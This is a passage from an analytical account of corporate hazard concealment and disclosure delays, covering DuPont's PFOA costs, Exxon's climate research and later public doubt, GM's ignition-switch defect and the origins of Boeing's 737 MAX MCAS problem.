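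- Reilly wrote his emails in the short period before people understood that company servers kept them and that courts could demand them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just accepted claims for medical monitoring, which most states still reject.
- The class's lawyers used the settlement to collect blood samples instead of simply dividing up the money.

Once Bilott had taken the case, the other three events became more likely. He chose the state court because of the new rule on monitoring, and he and his colleagues pushed for the blood tests. If the four events had been independent and each had an even chance, all four would have happened about 6 per cent of the time.

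Exposure also did not require all four events. Bilott had DuPont's files in 2000 and the EPA had his brief in March 2001, before the class action existed. The emails, the monitoring rule and the blood tests mainly increased what DuPont paid. Suppose that the EPA's penalty required only Bilott, that the initial class settlement also required the emails and the monitoring rule, and that everything later required the blood tests as well. With even odds for each event, DuPont's expected bill is about $6 million in 1984 value, still well below the cost of the incinerator. The bill would equal that cost only if each event had about a two-in-three chance. So the conclusion that polluting paid still holds, even though exposure itself was much more likely than 6 per cent.

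In hindsight, disclosure also looks less likely than it was, because almost any disclosure seems improbable when described in enough detail. Ron Motley's discovery of an evidence log in Newark is another example. A manager in 1984 needed to estimate the chance that any route would lead to a courtroom, and by 2000 there were other routes. 3M announced that May that it would stop making several of these chemicals, and by June DuPont was corresponding with the EPA about PFOA. If there were four independent routes, each with a 6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 22 per cent, close to the corrected break-even figure of 23 per cent.

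The managers evidently took the threat of lawsuits seriously, since they expected liability to decide the matter. But the cost of a lawsuit decades away was very small when discounted to 1984. If the same bill had come due in 1989, its 1984 value would have been about $640 million, and the incinerator would have been worth buying even with only a 3 per cent chance of DuPont being caught.

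## Oil companies' climate research: journalists and archives

Reporters who set out in 2015 to learn what Exxon had known about climate change found the evidence in university archives, old scientific journals and private files. They did not have the power of a court order, which Robert Bilott had needed to see DuPont's files on PFOA. Exxon's scientists had studied global warming seriously for about a decade and had published much of what they found. From about 1989 the company told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on.

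### Exxon's research, 1977 to the mid-1980s

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's top executives that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. A year later he told a wider group of managers that outside researchers estimated a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the world by 2 to 3 degrees Celsius on average and by as much as 10 degrees at the poles. He thought there were five to ten years before hard decisions about energy "might become critical". InsideClimate News, a small non-profit newsroom, opened its 2015 series with his talks. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the series.

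Black was passing on publicly available science. In 1965 a panel of advisers had told President Johnson that fossil fuels might measurably change the climate by 2000. Black himself had helped draft a National Academy of Sciences report that discussed the build-up of carbon dioxide, and in 1977 the academy called for "a lively sense of urgency" about it.

Exxon decided to do some of the science itself. Henry Shaw, who led the early work, argued in 1978 that the company needed a team credible enough to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". Nobody knew how much of the extra carbon dioxide came from fuel and how much from cutting down forests, or how fast the oceans were absorbing it. If they were absorbing it quickly, the oil industry would have more time to adjust.

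In August 1979 Exxon fitted instruments to one of its largest supertankers, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and water between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. It budgeted more than $1 million for the project over three years, out of a research budget of $300 million a year. Taro Takahashi of Columbia University joined on condition that the team could publish whatever it found. Exxon cancelled the project in 1982, after federal funding fell through. By then the team had published only a paper on its methods. Takahashi later used the measurements in a study that estimated that the oceans absorb about 20 per cent of human carbon dioxide emissions. In 2015 an Exxon spokesman said the voyages "had nothing to do with CO2 emissions", but Exxon's Henry Shaw had written in 1979 that they would help show how carbon dioxide might increase in the atmosphere.

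Exxon then turned to computer models of how temperatures respond to added carbon dioxide. It hired the astronomer Brian Flannery and the mathematician Andrew Callegari, who worked with Martin Hoffert of New York University. They examined a reassuring theory from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that extra evaporation in the tropics would keep warming below about 1 degree. They found that the world overall would warm more than that even if the equator stayed cooler.

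In September 1982 Roger Cohen, a research manager at Exxon, reported that the company's results agreed with the scientific consensus that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 degrees of warming, give or take 1.5. He warned that publishing the results might draw attention to Exxon's main business, but recommended publishing them anyway. At least three peer-reviewed papers followed in 1983 and 1984.

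The staff disagreed about how bad the effects would be. In 1981 one scientist wrote that the change would at first be "well short of catastrophic". Cohen objected that it was "distinctly possible" that warming after 2030 would be catastrophic for a large part of the world's population. In November 1982 the environmental affairs office sent 15 executives and managers a 43-page primer, which they were not to pass to outsiders. According to the primer, heading off global warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". But it also called big changes in energy use premature while the science was so uncertain.

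### From publicity to doubt

At first Exxon wanted people to know about its research. *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015) quotes a 1980 plan for "achieving national recognition" of the programme. That year Shaw told a commission set up by Congress that it was timely to consider ways of reducing emissions. Exxon told its shareholders much less. Its annual reports to securities regulators did not discuss the carbon problem, although the problem already worried managers who wanted to develop a gas field off Indonesia that contained a vast amount of carbon dioxide.

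Oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, and Exxon dismissed many of the people working on climate. In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the Senate that global warming had begun. The following year Flannery warned in a company newsletter that the effects of regulation on Exxon would "come sooner" than those of climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times. Exxon helped found the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of large companies that lobbied against limits on emissions until 2002.

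In 1990, a shareholder asked Exxon for a plan to cut its emissions, and the board replied that the facts and the projected effects were "very unclear". The Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (2015) compares this answer with the work of engineers at Exxon and its Canadian affiliate, Imperial Oil, who were using climate projections to plan operations in the far north.

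Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1996 that the evidence on whether people were significantly affecting the climate was "inconclusive". In Beijing the next year, he falsely said that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2000, an advertisement called "Unsettled Science" used data from the ocean scientist Lloyd Keigwin, who complained that Exxon had distorted his work.

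### How two teams found the story

The idea came from David Sassoon, the publisher of InsideClimate News. In autumn 2014 he had met Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Ellsberg urged him to look for whistleblowers in energy companies. Sassoon's reporters were unenthusiastic when he proposed the project in January 2015. One of them, Neela Banerjee, recalls in Inside Climate News' *How We Got the Exxon Story* that the industry looked like "a sprawling haystack".

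The journalists spent a few months researching several oil companies, a coal company and the main oil trade association. Then Michael MacCracken, a former federal climate scientist, told them that Exxon had collaborated with academics on climate models in the early 1980s. In March another journalist shared a link to the transcript of a 1980 congressional hearing. Banerjee searched it for oil companies' names and found only one entry, for Henry Shaw of Exxon, who had helped write a report attached to the transcript.

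Shaw had died in 2003, but she found a published paper about the tanker through his name. She and her colleagues traced his three surviving co-authors, who suggested other former employees to call. Four reporters worked on the story, almost full time from June. They read hundreds of pages of internal documents and searched archives in Texas, Massachusetts and Washington. According to their entry for the Online Journalism Awards, they obtained previously unpublished company memos and printed them with their sources' permission. Climate scientists of the period told them, when asked, that Exxon's caution in those years had been normal. The first article appeared on 16 September 2015, eight months after the project began.

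Recent graduates of Columbia University's journalism school had started a separate investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published from October. According to the newspaper, they used Imperial Oil's papers at the Glenbow Museum in Calgary and Exxon's historical collection at the University of Texas. Exxon's collection included an internal review from the early 1990s which said that climate change could have serious effects, contrary to the company's public position.

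### Why nobody had looked earlier

Journalists and campaigners had been writing about Exxon's lobbying since the 1990s, and some of the plans had leaked. In 1998 *The New York Times* obtained a memo that Exxon's chief lobbyist had helped to produce. It defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". This coverage made Exxon's views look settled, and reporters who assumed the company had always rejected the science had little reason to search for years when it had not.

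MacCracken and Hoffert knew about Exxon's research and were not keeping it secret, but apparently no reporter had asked either of them the right question. MacCracken had edited some of the research, and in 2002 he wrote to Raymond to protest at how far the company had moved from the mainstream. Hoffert's name was on the published papers.

Cost mattered too. Banerjee told Daley, in an interview for the Society of Environmental Journalists, that many newsrooms don't let reporters leave daily coverage for months to investigate. InsideClimate News had to hire extra staff to keep up with the daily news. Lawyers could have paid for such an investigation, but climate change has few identifiable victims, so nobody like Rose Cipollone or Wilbur Tennant had brought them a claim against Exxon.

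Two teams found the same story within weeks of each other, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find once someone looked. But the delay meant that some witnesses could no longer be interviewed. Black died in 1988, and Banerjee found that other witnesses were dead or had dementia. She could not establish who had decided that Exxon should start casting doubt on the science, or whether anyone had argued against it.

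### Exxon's defence

ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, rejected the accusations at once. ExxonMobil (2015) called InsideClimate News an advocacy website funded by anti-oil activists and said the site had picked out a few documents, most of which the company had already made public. In a press release later that month, ExxonMobil said it had supported climate science openly for nearly 40 years. It said activists had taken employees' remarks out of context to suggest that researchers reached "definitive conclusions" decades ago, and had ignored other statements in which the same researchers recognised that the science was still developing.

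An Exxon spokesman pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers and said that the company's scientists had always stayed within mainstream opinion. Another told reporters that Exxon could not have had definitive knowledge "before the world's scientists" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*).

Much of this is right. Black's warning was second-hand, and a 1982 internal document said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming. The tanker project ended before researchers could answer its main question. Econlib, an economics website, fairly asks whether Exxon's research ever resolved the questions that prompted it. The company also published its modelling results in a journal rather than suppressing them.

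The defence is weaker for the years after 1989, because Exxon cannot cite its mainstream research as proof of good faith when its chief executive was telling audiences that the planet had cooled. The public also did not know what Black had told the executives, what the primer said or how engineers were using climate projections in the Arctic. Exxon deliberately kept the primer inside the company, but whether it concealed a danger in any wider sense is disputed, because the danger was public.

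The length of the delay therefore depends on what people were reading.

| | Readers of specialist work | Readers of newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| First internal danger sign | 1977, Black's briefing | 1977, Black's briefing |
| Hazard disclosure | 1965, report to the president | 1988, Hansen's testimony |
| Knowledge disclosure | 1983, Exxon's journal papers | 2015, InsideClimate News |
| Delay to hazard disclosure | minus 12 years | 11 years |
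| Delay to knowledge disclosure | 6 years | 38 years |

The 6-year figure favors Exxon, because the papers showed what its scientists thought but not what its executives had been told. Even so, the shareholder who received the board's answer in 1990 could have quoted Exxon's own scientists in reply, if he or she had known where to find the papers.

### Counting what the company wrote

ExxonMobil invited its critics to read all the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They asked whether the company had misled the public, which they distinguished from whether it had suppressed research. They collected 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 advertisements in *The New York Times* written in the style of editorials.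 They classified each by whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by people.

To avoid penalising reasonable caution, they excused doubts about whether the climate was warming if they were published up to 1990, and doubts about the human role if they were published up to 1995. The UN's climate panel reached its conclusions on the two questions in those years. The results below cover the documents that took a position.

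| Type of document | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 12% |

Eighty-one per cent of the advertisements expressed doubt. In a statement, ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and described its authors as activists campaigning against the company. ExxonMobil also commissioned a review from Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of analysis, who argued that the coding was biased and the documents badly chosen.

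One of the two researchers classified all the documents, and the other independently classified a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall position in 89 per cent of cases. This shows that they applied the rules in the same way, but the result would have been more convincing if the coders had not known what they were looking for. Nearly all the doubt in the internal documents is also excused under the cut-off dates, since few of these documents are later than 1995, while some of the advertisements are as late as 2004. Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern when they compared only the years in which the document types overlapped.

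A more serious objection is that the advertisements from before the merger were Mobil's, while most of the internal documents were Exxon's, so a contradiction between them does not show that either company was hypocritical. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 with additional documents showing that Mobil was also doing mainstream climate research while its advertisements disputed the science, and that Exxon had published doubts of its own. This largely answers the objection, although it makes the original percentages less useful as a measure of either company.

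In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf compared Exxon's forecasts with the warming that followed. They found 16 projections of global temperature in company documents from 1977 to 2003, some made by Exxon's scientists and some taken by them from others. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming, the projections averaged 72 per cent. The forecasts Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

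Exxon's scientists were clearly competent, but they were uncertain about forecasts that proved accurate. Cohen's 1982 range was 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, and a manager reading it could not have known that the middle would prove about right. The study is better evidence against Raymond, who ridiculed climate models in 1997, when his own company's models had been performing well for 15 years.

### The lawsuits

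New York's attorney general began investigating Exxon in 2015 and sued in 2018, alleging that the company had deceived investors about how it managed the risks of climate change. The case went to trial before Judge Barry Ostrager in October 2019. In its closing argument the state dropped two of its four counts, both for fraud. ExxonMobil (2020) said in a court filing that this effectively conceded that the state had no evidence of intent. In December 2019 Ostrager rejected the other two counts, finding that the state had not proved that Exxon misled investors. He stressed that this was a securities case, not a climate change case, so the ruling clears Exxon of deceiving shareholders about its accounting but does not settle whether its advertisements misled the public.

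Massachusetts sued Exxon during the New York trial, on behalf of consumers as well as investors. The Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp* shows how slowly the case has moved. A judge refused to dismiss it in June 2021, and the two sides have been fighting over discovery since. In April 2025 the court ordered the consulting firm McKinsey to hand over two documents that Exxon had claimed were privileged.

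In early 2026 Exxon asked for a protective order, apparently to stop Massachusetts from pursuing some lines of inquiry. The state filed its opposition in April and included some of the documents it had already obtained in discovery, to show that the inquiries were relevant. Exxon's attempt to limit discovery therefore helped make those documents public, though few people noticed until October, when *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported on them.

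*New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026) describes two of these documents. Regunberg advocates for the lawsuits and has chosen the most damaging material. One document is a 1992 paper predicting that thinner Arctic ice would make offshore drilling "easier and less costly", which adds detail to what the Los Angeles Times reported in 2015. The other is the sworn testimony of Joseph Weissman, who worked on Exxon's attempt to make fuel from algae. Asked about a 2018 company press release promoting the project as a climate solution, he called all its clauses "patently false" and said he had told the company so. His objection became public eight years after the release, in a lawsuit that was already under way.

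The U.S. House Oversight Committee questioned the heads of four oil companies in October 2021, then subpoenaed the companies' files and released a selection in 2022. Supran testified before the Senate Budget Committee in 2024. According to Inside Climate News' *The Impact of ‘Exxon Knew’ Smoking-Gun Documents Endures*, the documents published in 2015 have served as evidence in dozens of legal cases.

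Nearly 60 state and local governments have sued over climate change, by the companies' count (BNN Bloomberg, *Facing climate lawsuits, Big Oil again turns to U.S. Supreme Court*, 2026). Many of those suits may depend on one that Boulder, Colorado, filed against Exxon and Suncor Energy in 2018. The two companies, with the Trump administration's support, argue that federal law rules out such claims. The Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. In *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, Drugmand (2026) reports that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broader constitutional arguments. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open.

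Four weeks later, an Oregon judge allowed Multnomah County to pursue a $51 billion suit against Exxon and other companies. Multnomah County (2026) reported that the judge held the alleged wrong to be misrepresentation and failure to warn, with emissions only part of how the harm occurred. Under that reasoning, a court has to examine what the companies knew, and the county can demand their files. A Supreme Court ruling for Exxon and Suncor could end many of these cases before the plaintiffs see any documents.

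## The GM ignition switch: a plaintiff's engineer compares two parts

When Ken and Beth Melton sued General Motors, some of their best evidence was an ignition switch that anyone could buy from a GM dealer for about $30. An engineer working for them compared it with the switch from their daughter's car and found a change that had baffled GM's own investigators.

### How the switch failed

In the affected cars, a spring inside the ignition switch pressed a small plunger into a notch, which held the key in the "run" position. If the spring and plunger were too weak, a bump in the road, a heavy key ring or the driver's knee could turn the key back to "accessory". The engine then stopped, and the car became harder to control because the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that fires the airbags also lost power, so the airbags stopped working.

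GM specified a turning resistance of at least 15 newton-centimetres. A switch from 2005 measured only 9.24, according to exhibits from McSwain Engineering (2014), the firm that employed the Meltons' engineer. About 310 grams hanging from the key 3 centimetres from the centre of the lock could turn that switch, compared with 510 grams for a switch that just met the specification. The long slot in the key made the problem worse because the key ring could slide to one end, where it had more leverage.

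### What GM knew by 2006

Much of the internal record comes from facts that GM admitted in 2015 to avoid prosecution and that prosecutors filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). In 2001 and early 2002, the supplier repeatedly rated the switch "Not OK" in tests. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of it, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell". A stronger switch might have caused delay, extra cost and electrical problems, so he told the supplier to carry on. GM started selling the Saturn Ion with this switch in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

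Drivers, journalists and GM's own staff soon reported engines cutting out. GM opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it the following March, because no proposed fix made "an acceptable business case". One improvement to the key would have cost less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought losing power steering and brakes might be dangerous. He wanted a remedy whatever it cost, but he lost the argument. In June 2005 two safety executives test-drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off.

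That month, GM publicly announced that Cobalt drivers could cut the engine by bumping the key, and told a newspaper that this was not a safety issue. The Cleveland Plain Dealer found it "pretty funny to hear somebody pretend" that it wasn't. GM did not mention the airbags. Some employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the key in the wrong position, but the engineers deciding whether a stall was dangerous did not have this in mind.

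Later in 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin about an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. A senior manager ordered the word "stall" left out of the bulletin to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Only about 430 customers received the insert.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger for new cars, but GM did nothing about the cars already on the road. Contrary to GM practice, DeGiorgio kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them.

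### Brooke Melton's Cobalt

In March 2010 Brooke Melton, 29, lost control of her 2005 Cobalt on a Georgia highway, hit an oncoming car and died. She had taken the car to a dealer because the ignition had switched off without warning, and her father told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she died the day after getting it back. Her parents sued GM in 2011. The car's data recorder showed that the key had been in the accessory position, and their lawyer, Lance Cooper, learned of GM's bulletins to dealers.

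The family hired Mark Hood, a Florida engineer. According to a New York Times account quoted in Deadline Detroit, he photographed, X-rayed and dismantled the switch in the autumn of 2012 but still could not explain why the engine had shut off. Then he bought a replacement. Its plunger was 12.2 millimetres long, compared with 10.6 in a 2005 switch, its spring was also longer, and turning the key took almost twice as much force.

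Because the two versions had the same part number, a customer who asked for the old switch got the new one. The unchanged number had hidden the redesign from people inside GM, but it helped Hood discover it. His comparison was evidence of what GM knew, because someone must have decided to strengthen the part.

In April 2013 Cooper questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him X-rays of the two plungers. DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. He recalls telling two supervisors and being advised to leave the matter to the legal department. The Meltons' side questioned about 30 people, including about 12 GM engineers, according to Claims Journal (2014).

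In July GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous, and that Cooper could argue convincingly that GM "essentially has done nothing" about it for nine years. GM settled at the end of August for $5 million. Private settlements often keep such evidence from the public, but in October GM's supplier sent GM documents confirming the 2006 change. GM decided on a recall on 31 January 2014 and announced it a week later. The recall began with about 700,000 cars and grew to 2.59 million.

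### Why the part number misled GM

GM's own investigators had been working on the same problem. In 2007, an engineer who assisted the company's lawyers began tracking Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had not opened. By 2011 he had noticed that the failures seemed to affect model years 2005 to 2007 but not later ones. The part number implied that the later cars had the same switch, so a bad switch seemed unlikely to explain the difference. The investigators looked for an electrical fault instead.

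In spring 2012, GM investigators visited a salvage yard, where one of them noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt. A colleague went to a bait shop to buy fishing scales to measure the force. In May they returned with better equipment and found that the switches in most of the older cars turned with less force than the specification required, while those in cars built after some point in 2006 met it. DeGiorgio had told the lead investigator that there had been no relevant change to the switch.

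The part number explains much of the confusion before these visits, but it is a poor excuse for the delay afterwards. By the end of May GM's staff knew which cars had weak switches and that a weak switch could disable the airbags. They could have recalled those cars without knowing why the switches in newer cars were better. They could also have opened two switches and compared them, as Hood later did.

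A Wisconsin state trooper had concluded much earlier, in February 2007, that the key had slipped and disabled the airbags in a crash that killed two teenagers. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that he found one of GM's bulletins and five complaints about stalling Cobalts. GM had his report in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switches recalled seeing it before 2014.

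### What the regulator missed

GM also sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June 2007. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither noted the possible link between the switch and the airbags. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) attributes the failure to poor data, training and supervision.

Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the cars GM eventually recalled. But it sorted reports by component, and evidence about this one switch ended up under many headings. A driver complained in 2003 that his knee had shut off an Ion's engine, twice at 65 miles per hour, and a contractor filed the complaint under headlights, among other headings. GM, which chose the categories for its own reports, put an employee's account of a stall under engine cooling and listed no component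 for the Wisconsin crash.

In September 2007 an NHTSA employee proposed investigating Cobalts and Ions whose airbags had failed to open, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal that November without recording its reasons. Staff later said the panel had blamed unworn seat belts and the cars leaving the road. One investigator had also found that such complaints were about as common for similar cars. That comparison was reasonable, but it could not show whether the Cobalt failures had a common cause.

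The NHTSA employee assigned to watch for new cases left in 2008, and nobody took over. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read, and staff did not notice until after the recall. They had reviewed one of the 13 airbag reports from 2012 and 2013 that may have concerned the switch.

The majority staff of a House committee concluded in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) that by 2007 the regulator, NHTSA, had enough information to identify a potential defect. They found that NHTSA had some of the same problems as GM, including poor information sharing and a weak understanding of how the cars worked.

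### Incompetence or concealment

In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* summarises his finding as a pervading atmosphere of incompetence and neglect.

GM had divided the problem among so many groups that no one was responsible for it. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee that included engineers from different vehicle systems to notice when a fault in one affected another. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas found that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without any identifiable decision-maker. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive,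 told him about the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that no one intends to carry out. GM dismissed 15 employees.

Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but his test was narrow. In testimony printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), he said he had found nobody who deliberately withheld evidence that they considered to be safety information. An employee who kept stalls from the regulator would pass that test if he thought of a stall as only an inconvenience.

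The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and said it left out documents showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. Valukas had ties to GM, which he also represented in the 2015 criminal settlement. The plaintiffs' lawyers he contacted did not reply, so he learned about the lawsuits mainly from GM's side. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that some testimony about GM's e-mails stayed confidential until November 2014, when a court unsealed it at the request of a plaintiffs' lawyer.

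The criminal settlement is stronger evidence of concealment, because GM agreed that the facts in it were true. From the spring of 2012, GM staff who knew that the switch could disable airbags handled the matter "offline", outside the normal recall process, to give the company time to prepare its explanation. GM took about 20 months to report the defect, although the law required it to report a known safety defect within five working days. In October 2012 and November 2013, its staff gave NHTSA misleading presentations about how promptly GM handled recalls. Meanwhile, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch, all with GM safety certificates. In June 2013, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the airbag did not open.

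GM paid $900 million in September 2015, and prosecutors agreed to defer charges of wire fraud and concealing the defect from NHTSA. They charged no individuals (Bloomberg, 2015). The transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, said GM had "actively concealed the truth" (Michigan Public, 2015). The Arizona Attorney General (2018) alleged that the company that emerged from GM's 2009 bankruptcy had known about the defect from its first day, which is more than GM has admitted.

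Valukas and the prosecutors can both be largely right, because the evidence of deliberate concealment mostly dates from 2012 on. Before then, GM's main failure was that nobody put the information together, although the company deliberately left "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid the regulator's attention.

### From 13 deaths to 124

In June 2014 Barra still put the number of known deaths at 13. GM counted only crashes in which the switch might have stopped a front airbag from opening. It did not count Brooke Melton, as her parents pointed out, because nobody had claimed that her front airbag should have opened. The Ion's recorder stopped when the car lost power, so it could not show the key's position.

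That summer GM set up a compensation fund and let Kenneth Feinberg, an outside lawyer, decide who qualified. Barra said the fund should reach everyone who had been seriously injured or had lost a relative because of the switch, and that it was an alternative to going to court. Families now had a reason to report crashes that GM had never counted. By 12 June 2015 the fund had approved 114 death claims. GM still acknowledged only 15 deaths at the time of the criminal settlement. By then the fund's total was 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

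The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but it depends on the fund's rules and on who applied. It may include some deaths that the switch did not cause, and it leaves out victims whose families never made a claim.

### The delay

The length of the delay depends on how much GM had to understand before its evidence counted as a danger sign. The stalling and the airbag failures also became public at different times.

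| Start date | Evidence inside GM | Delay to news of stalling, June 2005 | Delay to recall, February 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Approval of a switch below specification | 3 years | 12 years |
| 2005 | Safety executives switch off a Cobalt with a knee | 0 years | 9 years |
| 2006 | Stronger switch for new cars | minus 1 year | 8 years |

The fairest date to count from is 2005. DeGiorgio knew in 2002 that the switch was weak, but a part can miss its specification without endangering anyone. Counting from 2006 would ignore what the safety executives had already seen for themselves.

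The nine years are the delay to hazard disclosure for the airbags, and also to knowledge disclosure, because the recall and the inquiries that followed it in 2014 showed how long GM had known about the switch. Prosecutors counted only the 20 months from the spring of 2012, when GM staff clearly understood that the switch could disable the airbags. The first death that GM admitted knowing about at the time was in July 2004, when a 37-year-old mother crashed her Ion and the airbags did not deploy.

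## Boeing's 737 MAX: crashes, then reporters and investigators

The GM switch killed people one or two at a time, in crashes that looked like bad driving. A Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, so investigators started looking for the cause immediately. Within two years, outsiders could read much of what Boeing's engineers had written about the fault. That was unusually fast, but a second 737 MAX had already crashed, less than five months after the first, killing another 157 people.

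### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Boeing needed an aircraft to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus and thought it had no time to design one from scratch, so it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

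The old engines already hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, engine thrust now tended to push it up further. This could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, requires it to resist smoothly.

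Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS brought the nose down, without any command from the pilots, by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, built for an Air Force tanker, used two sensors.

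### What Boeing knew before passengers flew

The 737 MAX carried its first paying passengers in May 2017. More than four years earlier, on 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about a simulator exercise in which MCAS activated when it should not have. One pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", because by then the plane could not be kept from going too fast. At least six versions of an internal design document repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the people who knew about it were authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check the company's work on the FAA's behalf, but none of them told the FAA.

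The committee heavily emphasizes this test. It was a danger sign because it showed that one slow reaction could destroy the aircraft, and most crews would be reacting to a system they had never heard of. An engineer could still have read the test as reassuring, because the same design document put a typical reaction time at about four seconds, which is what FAA guidance assumes.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and gave it more control over the stabiliser at those speeds. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. One of the two managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee that he had not known that day that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly in the simulator.

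Other people at Boeing had seen parts of the problem. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept countering the pilot's adjustments, someone asked what MCAS would do with a faulty reading. A colleague wrongly replied that it would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was no, except that a pilot might struggle against MCAS and gradually end up badly out of trim, much as happened in both crashes.

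### Keeping MCAS out of the manuals

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. A 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines obliged Boeing to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 of the planes and had options on another 191, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing $391 million with that one customer.

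In June 2013 an email summarising a staff meeting warned that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The group agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system, but to keep calling it MCAS internally. An authorised representative approved the plan.

About three hours after the managers approved the 2016 redesign, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. An FAA official who had not heard about the redesign agreed. Gates, Kamb and Miletich reported in *Newly public Boeing documents cite ‘catastrophic’ 737 scenario* that Forkner's reason was that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This was no longer true after the redesign.

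The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the request in March 2016. His own messages suggest that he did not. In November 2016 he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". This suggests that he knew about the redesign by then, yet in January 2017 he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from another document, the table of differences between the MAX and the older 737. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would not allow anyone to require simulator training and would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried.

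### From the first crash to the House report

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times.

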